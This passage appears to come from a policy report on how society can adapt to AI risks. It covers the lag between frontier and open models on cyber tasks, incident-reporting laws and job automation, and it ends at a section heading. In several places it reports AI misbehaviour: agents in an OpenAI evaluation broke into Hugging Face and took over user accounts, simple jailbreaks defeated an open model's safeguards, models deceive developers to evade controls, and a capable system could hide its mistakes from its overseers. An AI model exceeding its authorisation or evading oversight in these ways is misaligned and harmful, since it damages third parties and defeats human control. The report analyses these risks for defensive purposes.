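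A random code of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values. If a million other requests in the same period each contained one such code, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1 in 2,200. Chocron and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with simple codes when the operator isn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could filter out strange codes, so the researchers also developed canaries made of information the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's particular combination of subject, layout and style. Removing that information makes the agent worse at its task.

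The method doesn't work on agents whose operators run an open-weight model on their own computers. It also assumes that the vendor is honest and that the authorised body can get the signal to the agent in time. Investigators can already trace agents by combining records from several organisations, but only slowly and case by case. A faster search needs strict rules, because a government could use it to find out who had been asking a model about a protest.

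### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems during an OpenAI evaluation. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the framework would class this as an accident, even though it looked like a deliberate attack to the people at Hugging Face.

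Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that entered through the company's system for processing datasets, took credentials and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend. The company did not yet know who was responsible when it published the disclosure. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it found nothing wrong when it checked the software it distributes.

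If the initial harm is unauthorised access, Hugging Face's response was remedy. An AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and revealed the intrusion. Staff then revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the flaws. Closing the flaws is also a defence against the next intruder. They also changed their alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

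To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is an example of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since safeguards meant to stop hackers also blocked a victim from investigating a hack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident, but it doesn't conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

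Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI was investigating separately. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

Hugging Face could have used an agent identifier to work out whom to contact, but only if the agents had kept showing it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent the site unusual files as early as 13 May. Linking accounts to people might therefore have identified the wrong person, since tracing those files through the accounts would have led to those two users. Researchers who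 reviewed Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence thought the agents were looking for weaknesses, but saw no sign that they had got in at that point.

Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July breach by catching this behaviour in May. That is plausible, though OpenAI would also have had to understand the cause and fix it. The company says it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the activity he found.

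Outsiders also found activity at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and on a dormant German wiki. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. These cases may exaggerate how often operators miss incidents, because an incident that an operator stops early is less likely to reach the news. They still strongly support giving outsiders a way to report an agent and a right to an answer, since the operator may not know there is anything to report.

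### What one company discloses

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to assess whether companies that deploy agents help the rest of society cope with them. They use "resilience" more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do. Their 16 indicators cover how far a company exposes society to agents, how it helps people respond when one fails, and how it helps them reduce the risk over time. They applied the indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents, searching for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages.

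The documents contain a lot about identifying agents, testing their capabilities and logging their actions. Microsoft sells tools that let administrators find agents without an accountable owner, and some of its audit records show whether a person reviewed a decision. Simons and colleagues found much less about disclosing incidents and no commitment to an emergency shutdown, although Microsoft offers tools that can block an agent's risky actions.

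Compensation for victims was another gap. "Error remediation" had 15 matching passages, one of the highest totals, but "remediation" in these documents generally means fixing computer systems, so the passages offer little help to someone harmed by an agent.

Simons and colleagues think that companies do most where safety also helps sell products, and least where a commitment would cost them money. This fits what Microsoft says in its documents, where it offers tools for overseeing agents while encouraging customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers". But evidence from one company can't establish a general pattern. The study also covers only what Microsoft has published, so the company may do more than it discloses, or less than it promises. The researchers haven't yet tested whether other people would classify the passages the same way.

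### Would adaptation help against a takeover?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society should use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widespread to prepare for its misuse. She explicitly excludes the risk that AI systems themselves take control. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help there because, she argues, people have long experience with new tools in the wrong hands but none with machines smarter and more capable than they are.

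People can prepare for things that have never happened, so lack of experience isn't a decisive objection. A greater difficulty is that nearly every measure in this section needs someone who can see what the AI is doing and overrule it. A system much more capable than its reviewers could hide its mistakes from them, and an AI auditor built on the same model might share the system's flaws. Removing the system is a particularly weak remedy if the agency responsible for removing it also depends on it. Adaptation is probably most useful while people are losing control gradually and institutions can still take decisions back from AI.

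Hugging Face's response is mildly encouraging, because the company had no warning and still detected and contained a large group of agents. But those agents left more than 17,000 events for it to analyse, and a system that was good at hiding might leave far fewer.

Better evidence would come from experiments in which people with weaker AI tools try to catch a stronger system set up to evade them. If the overseers kept catching it as the capability gap grew, Toner's doubt would be less persuasive. Governments and companies could also run drills in which they switch off their AI decision-makers and work without them for a week. A failed drill would reveal a dangerous dependence while there was still time to reduce it. A successful drill would be reassuring about systems that let people switch them off, but not about a system attempting a takeover, which wouldn't let people do so.

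## The lag between frontier AI and widely available AI

In a 2025 essay, Toner is more hopeful about adapting to misuse than to an AI takeover, partly because a dangerous capability usually appears in a few closely guarded models before most criminals or terrorists can get it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time this leaves to prepare, which starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available.

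The buffer has two parts. Let $F$ be the forewarning, meaning the time between a clear forecast and the first frontier model with the capability. Let $L$ be the lag between that model and wide availability. The length of the buffer is then

$$B = F + L.$$

The buffer has no exact start or end. People predicted years ago that AI would get better at hacking, but a water company can't do much with such a vague prediction. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. When the buffer ends depends on who wants the capability. If an open-weight model needs a rack of servers, a rich criminal gang can use it the day it is released, but a teenager with a laptop can't.

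### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing needs to watch only the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox. A given capability gets cheaper over time, so a government with this kind of target would have to watch more and more people.

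Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. At first, the authorities could track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, chip export controls can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

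One reply is that the frontier also matters for misuse, because defenders with the best model can protect themselves against attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, so she counts frontier models as one of several tools defenders can use during the buffer.

### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

The first way is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner welcomes trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, because the results can show that a capability is close. The second is to delay wide availability. She supports limited delays, including the existing one, in which developers keep frontier models private and comparable open models follow months or years later. She opposes indefinite efforts to keep a capability from spreading.

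A month of delay is more useful than a month of forewarning, although both lengthen the buffer equally. During the lag, defenders may be able to use the new model and see what it can do. Before the lag begins, they have only a prediction, which may be as wrong as the one about the Zero Energy cyber range.

Delay is limited because a developer can hold back only its own model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

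### How far behind are open models?

Nobody can observe exactly when a capability becomes widely available, so researchers usually use the release of a comparable open-weight model as a proxy. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

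This method favours open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older model's, the lag grew to six months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. The Kimi figure matters more for the adaptation buffer because an attacker can download a model from any country.

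By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day, which gives a longer lag than measuring the leading open model only at its release.

Some studies measure cyber capabilities separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested two leading Chinese models on the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and on 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need over ten years' experience. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and compared them with human experts. The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight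 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), uses an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits.

| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
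| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Barry, about fifteen benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its result as a lag of 4 to 7 months. The upper end comes from GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

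The lag that AISI measures has shrunk since 2025, but AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's later estimate is longer, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. None of these figures applies to biology, where the lag could be quite different.

Frontier capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Toner estimates, more roughly, that a capability often goes from needing a world-class cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a couple of years. This longer lag matters most for attackers who can't afford to rent servers or who worry that renting them would leave records.

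### From benchmark scores to usable abilities

Benchmarks may understate the lag in usable ability. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so frontier capabilities may exist before outsiders can measure them. That extra time helps defenders only if the company warns them or gives them access.

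Long tasks also tend to widen the gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives overall, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required using one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

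Two models can also have similar lags but differ greatly in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay leading companies for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model a few months behind the frontier could do much more in 2026 than in 2025 because the frontier itself had advanced.

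A low price can make an open model more dangerous than its score suggests. In the Vals test, an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. An attacker with $50 could make about 20 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88 per cent. More attempts would help much less if the model kept failing because it lacked the same skill.

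### A seven-month buffer and a twelve-month programme

Suppose a country has 600 water-pumping stations with old controllers, and engineers can replace the controllers at 50 stations a month, so replacing them all takes 12 months. A new AI capability makes the old controllers easy to attack. If the country has three months of forewarning and the lag is four months, the buffer is seven months. When the buffer ends, engineers have protected 350 stations, and 250 are still exposed.

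The exposed number then falls to zero over the next five months. One way to measure the total exposure is in station-months, where one exposed station for one month counts as one. With a steady rate of work $r$ and a programme of $T$ months, the exposure after the buffer closes is

$$E = \frac{r(T - B)^2}{2},$$

which here comes to 625 station-months.

| Length of buffer | Stations still exposed when it closes | Exposure afterwards (station-months) | Saved by the last added month |
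|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 250 | 625 | – |
| 8 months | 200 | 400 | 225 |
| 9 months | 150 | 225 | 175 |
| 10 months | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| 11 months | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Each added month gives engineers time for another 50 stations, but the first added month prevents nine times as much exposure as the last, so even a short delay can be valuable when the buffer is much too short. The result also depends on how one measures the lag. Using Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months instead of four lengthens the buffer to nine months and cuts the exposure from 625 to 225. If the lag were only two months, roughly Kimi's figure at release, the exposure would be 1,225.

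These figures assume that work starts on the first day of the buffer. If the government spends four months finding money and hiring engineers, then protects 75 stations a month, it still finishes in 12 months, but it will have protected only 225 stations when the buffer ends, instead of 350. If it ignores the forecast, begins work only when the frontier model appears, and works at the original pace, it will have protected 200 stations by the end of the buffer.

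Some measures would fit easily within seven months. Station managers could probably take unneeded equipment off the internet in a few weeks, and write and rehearse a plan for running the pumps by hand within a couple of months. If these measures halved the risk at every exposed station, they would reduce expected harm as much as lengthening the buffer by about a month and a half. Replacing all the controllers would take longer than seven months, so it makes sense to start with the stations that serve the most people.

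The same is true of the measures Toner suggests for biology. A government could stockpile protective equipment fairly quickly, whereas a universal flu vaccine may take many years of research. Slow projects are still worthwhile because the capability will remain after the buffer ends. A controller installed in month 12 protects its station from then on. If the buffer is too short to complete the whole programme, that is a reason to start sooner.

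A new threat may also arrive before the work on the last one is finished. If the same engineers have to deal with both, work on each slows down. Toner says she is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI all arrive within a few years.

### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say is also good at building complete exploits on its own. The defenders therefore had a head start of a little over four months.

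Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which benefits if readers see its caution as useful and a competitor's open release as dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated the danger of open models, also judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold. Barry's estimate seems to conflict with this, because Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos Preview six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release. GLM-5.3 may be able to build complete exploits but be worse at cyber tasks overall.

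Defenders clearly used some of the time to find flaws. Mediafax's article includes a social media post about a study of 13 large American firms with access to Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms without access, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. But compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic also chose the participants, so they may have differed from other firms in ways that explain some of the increase.

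The study counted disclosed flaws, but machines can remain vulnerable after a flaw is disclosed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack people who hadn't received them yet.

It is also unclear how much harm the head start prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He had based it on how little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After serious flaws, including PHP2Shell, came to light in October, he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it.

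However, defenders had already worked with Mythos Preview for four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too. It also doesn't show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, because attackers may have needed time to learn how to use the new model.

### What shortens the buffer, or removes it

Theft can end the lag immediately for the thief, and for everyone if the thief publishes the model, so a government that relies on the lag also depends on the developer's security. In the pumping-station example, if the lag ends this way one month after the frontier model appears, the buffer shrinks from seven months to four and the exposure rises from 625 to 1,600 station-months.

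Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on a publicly available model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. More skilled attackers might do better. However, this kind of weakness may be temporary if the developer hosts the model and can repair the safeguard.

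New techniques can make already released models more dangerous. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle anyone with enough skill and computing power could have improved them in a similar way. A test of an open model in July may therefore understate what people can do with the same weights in August.

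An attacker can sometimes get more out of the same model by spending more on computing. Lyptus Research measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the model could process ten million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of two million. Lyptus also found that the length at a fixed budget had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress at that rate. If open models benefit similarly, an attacker who pays for more computing could already do things that a low-budget test suggests are months away. Testers should therefore use budgets that a serious attacker could afford.

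Frontier systems can also do harm before their capabilities spread. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Neither those users nor the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had to wait for an open model. In such cases the lag is zero, and society can prepare only during the forewarning. With three months of forewarning, engineers would have protected 150 of the 600 pumping stations. A developer can lengthen the forewarning by testing a model before using it widely, even inside the company, and promptly telling the people who would have to prepare.

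## The adaptation cycle and the capacity to carry it out

A developer's warning protects nobody until somebody acts on it. Bernardi and colleagues describe the work of adapting as a cycle with three steps:

1. **Assess the risks.** Identify and forecast the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. **Find responses.** Work out what society could do about each risk, and compare the options.
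3. **Implement and measure.** Put the chosen measures into practice, and check whether they work.

A water company might begin the first step by learning that new models can attack its old controllers. It then compares replacing the controllers with taking them offline. After engineers make the chosen change, they test whether an attacker can still get in. If so, the company returns to the first step to address the remaining risk.

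The third step can fail even when experts know what to do. The people who have to act may never hear about the risk, or may lack the money and skills. Some measures also need cooperation between organisations or countries that would each rather leave the effort to the others.

### Two meanings of resilience

In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to keep running the cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word to mean a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. RAND (2026) defines it similarly.

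Suppose a hospital has a good generator, bought by its previous managers, but nobody there now follows new threats. It has some resilience in the *Report*'s sense because it can absorb a blackout. It has very little in Bernardi and colleagues' sense because it won't notice when the danger changes. The meaning of "adaptation" differs too. In the *Report*, adaptation is only one of the four abilities, and means changing a system so that the next shock does less damage. In the framework, the generator itself counts as adaptation.

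Capacity is harder to inspect than physical equipment such as a generator, so the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using measurable indicators as proxies. One useful indicator might be the time between a clear warning and a finished response. The Belgian refrigeration company did fairly well by that measure, although it still had a tenth of its customers' units to fix after three weeks, which was too slow for some customers.

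### What the cycle needs to know

| Stage | Useful information | Who is likely to have it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Planned training runs, computing power, contents of the training data | Developers | Capabilities nobody predicted |
| Before deployment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, studies of how people interact with the system | Developers and outside testers | Uses the tests didn't cover |
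| In use | Which industries use a model, for what, and with which tools | Model hosts and application developers | Open-weight models on private computers |
| After incidents | What went wrong and whom it hurt | Victims, operators, journalists, regulators | Harm that nobody connects to AI |

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) discuss the last two rows in a position paper, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They want governments to take the lead because companies have little incentive to share what they know, and outside researchers have little access. A government could ask hosts how heavily each industry uses a model, and how often the model is unavailable. If half the country's hospitals relied on one host, the government could then find out before that host's first long outage.

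Some requests for data could backfire. The number of accounts a company closes for misuse is a rough measure of how common misuse is, but a company that has to publish the number has a reason to look less hard for misuse. Chat logs would reveal more but would considerably reduce users' privacy. Using logs from volunteers avoids some of that harm, but people who know they are sharing their logs may behave differently.

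Experience in other industries suggests that collecting information is not enough. According to the studies Stein and colleagues review, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One plausible reason is that poorer countries have less money to act on what investigators find, which would be a lack of resilience in Bernardi and colleagues' sense.

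### Why AI's part in a harm is hard to see

Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm far more indirectly and diffusely than smoking does. After a scam, for example, the victim's only evidence may be a well-written message that a person could have written, whereas after a road accident the car is still there.

The evidence is also scattered. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that developers, cloud providers and the companies that build applications each see only some of the signals. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These incidents were faults in the services themselves, which are probably easier to notice than a slight bias in hiring.

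Suppose biased software lowers one group's chance of a job interview from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst needs about 13,500 applicants from each group. An employer with 500 from each is very unlikely to detect it. Twenty-seven such employers could detect it by pooling their records, but only if someone knew they all used the same software. This is why Stein and colleagues want monitoring to be "interconnected", with records of use linked to records of harm.

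### The nine recommendations

Bernardi and colleagues end with nine recommendations in three groups:

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Measure and predict risks; build up outside scrutiny; establish incident reporting |
| Implementation | Release models in stages; improve AI literacy; punish known harmful uses |
| Strategy | Use AI for defence; cooperate internationally; invest in adaptation |

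Several of these support adaptation but are not themselves forms of it. Staged release, for example, restricts diffusion, and incident reporting reduces harm only if someone uses the reports.

Governments and companies have since acted on several of the recommendations, though not necessarily because of the paper. California, for example, has passed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

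The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists funding for resilience of $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic, $2 million from a joint Microsoft and OpenAI fund, and up to £4 million in British government grants. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a mixture of causes. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The *Report* suggests that resilience is underfunded partly because its benefits are spread so widely that no single funder captures much of them.

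### Laws on incident reporting

Progress has been clearest in incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and large developers that fail to do so risk a penalty of up to $1 million. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

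These laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticizes such rules because a developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. For example, a developer can discover a theft within days but never learn that someone used the stolen model to hurt people in another country.

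CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. Sidhu and colleagues show one exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

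Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. Suppose one dangerous failure in 100 injures somebody, and the law requires a report only after an injury. After 50 dangerous failures, there is a 61 per cent chance that the regulator has received no reports. A rule that covered near misses would have produced 50 reports, but somebody would have to read them, along with many reports of trivial faults.

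After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other companies' systems, California's governor ordered officials to propose a wider reporting duty that would cover such losses of control. The officials made their proposal in November 2026, but according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations aren't binding and need the legislature's approval.

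Many other places have hardly started making rules on serious incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compiled 105 records on the subject, 78 of which mark the absence of a rule. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on AI governance, but only two on reporting.

A legal duty to report incidents also doesn't show that reports are arriving. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly treats published records of specific incidents as a separate criterion from having a law. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Hospitals and banks will need more detail than that to learn from a particular failure.

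### One application: AI and jobs

*Societal Adaptation to AI Human-Labor Automation* (Rymon, 2024) applies the framework to labour automation, a risk that the original paper mentions only in passing. It was a four-week project for an AI governance course, so it is better treated as a trial of the framework than as a forecast of the labour market.

The first step of the cycle produces a threat model. Rymon's centres on mass unemployment, in a scenario between a full takeover by artificial general intelligence and the rapid creation of new jobs. In the framework's terms, the use is an employer replacing staff with AI, the initial harm is a worker losing her job, and the impact includes poverty and social unrest.

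For the second step, Rymon considers several responses. By the definitions in the framework, they fall into place as follows:

| Response | Category |
|---|---|
| Steer developers towards AI that complements workers | Capability-modifying intervention |
| Require a person's involvement in certain tasks | Avoidance |
| Tax automation | Avoidance |
| Reorient education | Defence if it helps people keep their jobs, remedy if it helps them find new ones |
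| Provide substitutes for the income and social benefits of work | Remedy |

The scheme is useful here because it separates slowing automation from coping with it. Rymon argues that changing what developers build can slow the transition for a while, but that society will have to adapt in the long run. On the remedy row, Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could leave people who lose their jobs financially better off than before, but wouldn't replace the colleagues or sense of purpose that a job can provide.

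Avoidance suits automation less well, because the "harmful use" is also the use that makes the technology valuable. Society loses nothing when a criminal gives up phishing, but when a tax stops a company from automating, its customers may pay higher prices.

The harm from each dismissal also depends on how many other people are dismissed around the same time. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs in a year, and each loses $10,000 before finding another, for a total of $10 million. If 10,000 people lose their jobs that year instead, each may search twice as long and lose $20,000, for a total of $200 million. Ten times as many dismissals would then cause 20 times the loss. Spreading the same dismissals over several years could therefore prevent much of the harm, even if it saved no jobs. An estimate that multiplies the number of dismissals by a fixed average loss would leave out this benefit.

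Relying on a single threat model can also lead a government to prepare for the wrong future. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, people have to move to new work as employers need different expertise. In the other, machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise. Retraining is a good response to the first but nearly useless in the second, so a government would need to plan for both and watch for signs of which is coming.

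For the third step, Rymon recommends "if-then commitments", in which a government decides in advance what it will do if a specified event occurs. For example, it might promise to extend unemployment benefits for any occupation in which unemployment reaches 8 per cent. That saves months of argument later, but Rymon warns that the rules may be badly specified. If companies keep their accountants but stop hiring new ones, unemployment among accountants could stay below 8 per cent while graduates fail to enter the profession, and the benefits would never be extended.

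### Testing whether a measure works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some are mature, such as the procedures companies follow after a cyberattack, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against AI in particular.

A good test of an adaptation measure compares people who have it with similar people who don't, over the same period, so that both groups face the same AI systems. The test should count the harm itself where possible, along with the measure's costs.

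Even a randomised trial can mislead if criminals change targets. Suppose a bank protects 10,000 customers and leaves another 10,000 unprotected, and each group would normally have 20 scam victims a year. The scammers switch to the unprotected customers, so the protected group has 10 victims and the other group has 30. The trial appears to show that protection cuts the risk by two-thirds, but there are still 40 victims in total. Comparing whole regions would give a better answer, unless the scammers also move between regions.

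Nobody can run such a trial on a rare disaster. Drills and near misses are the best substitutes, and they should cover everything a service depends on. According to the *Report*, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A drill confined to the airports might have missed this problem.

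### When the cycle is too slow

Careful testing takes time. The hospital system finished its phishing trial in 2023, and the researchers published their analysis in 2025. By then, a criminal could use a language model to tailor each message, a kind of attack the trial hadn't tested.

Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.7 months. Suppose that trend continues, and a model can do one-hour tasks when a government begins assessing a threat. If the government takes two years to finish its response, a newer model will by then be able to do 18-hour tasks. If it takes six months, the newer model will be able to do tasks of about two hours, and a defence designed for the original model is much more likely to still work.

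Responding late may also make the problem harder. Bernardi and colleagues worry that major disruption to the labour market could lead to economic difficulty and instability, which would be harder to deal with than early automation. By then, the government might also have less money and public trust.

Some measures go out of date faster than others. A filter trained on last year's scam messages may need constant revision, whereas a backup generator works however clever the attacker is, unless the attacker can disable it too. Such general measures also help with unforeseen incidents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges are hard to prepare for.

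A government can also start a cheap, reversible measure while the trial is still running. If it sets a date to review the results and says in advance what would lead it to end the measure, it gets some early protection without committing itself to something that doesn't work.

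## Climate mitigation and adaptation as a model for AI policy

Bernardi and colleagues use climate policy, where governments have worked through similar cycles for many years, to explain the difference between restricting AI capabilities and adapting to them. Climate mitigation means cutting net emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases so that the climate warms less, for example by closing a coal-fired power station. Climate adaptation means adjusting society so that the warming that does occur causes less harm, for example by raising a town's sea wall. Closing the power station corresponds to modifying or withholding an AI model, because both act on the source of the risk. Raising the sea wall corresponds to measures such as spam filters and backup generators.

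Bernardi and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, for their climate terms. In a passage on farming, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) divides adaptation into two kinds. In autonomous adaptation, people apply what they already know as the climate changes, such as when a farmer sows earlier because spring comes sooner. In planned adaptation, institutions increase people's capacity to adapt, for example by investing in new technology. Bernardi and colleagues also separate spontaneous from planned adjustment, but they would call much of the IPCC's planned adaptation "building resilience".

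### How adaptation became a taboo

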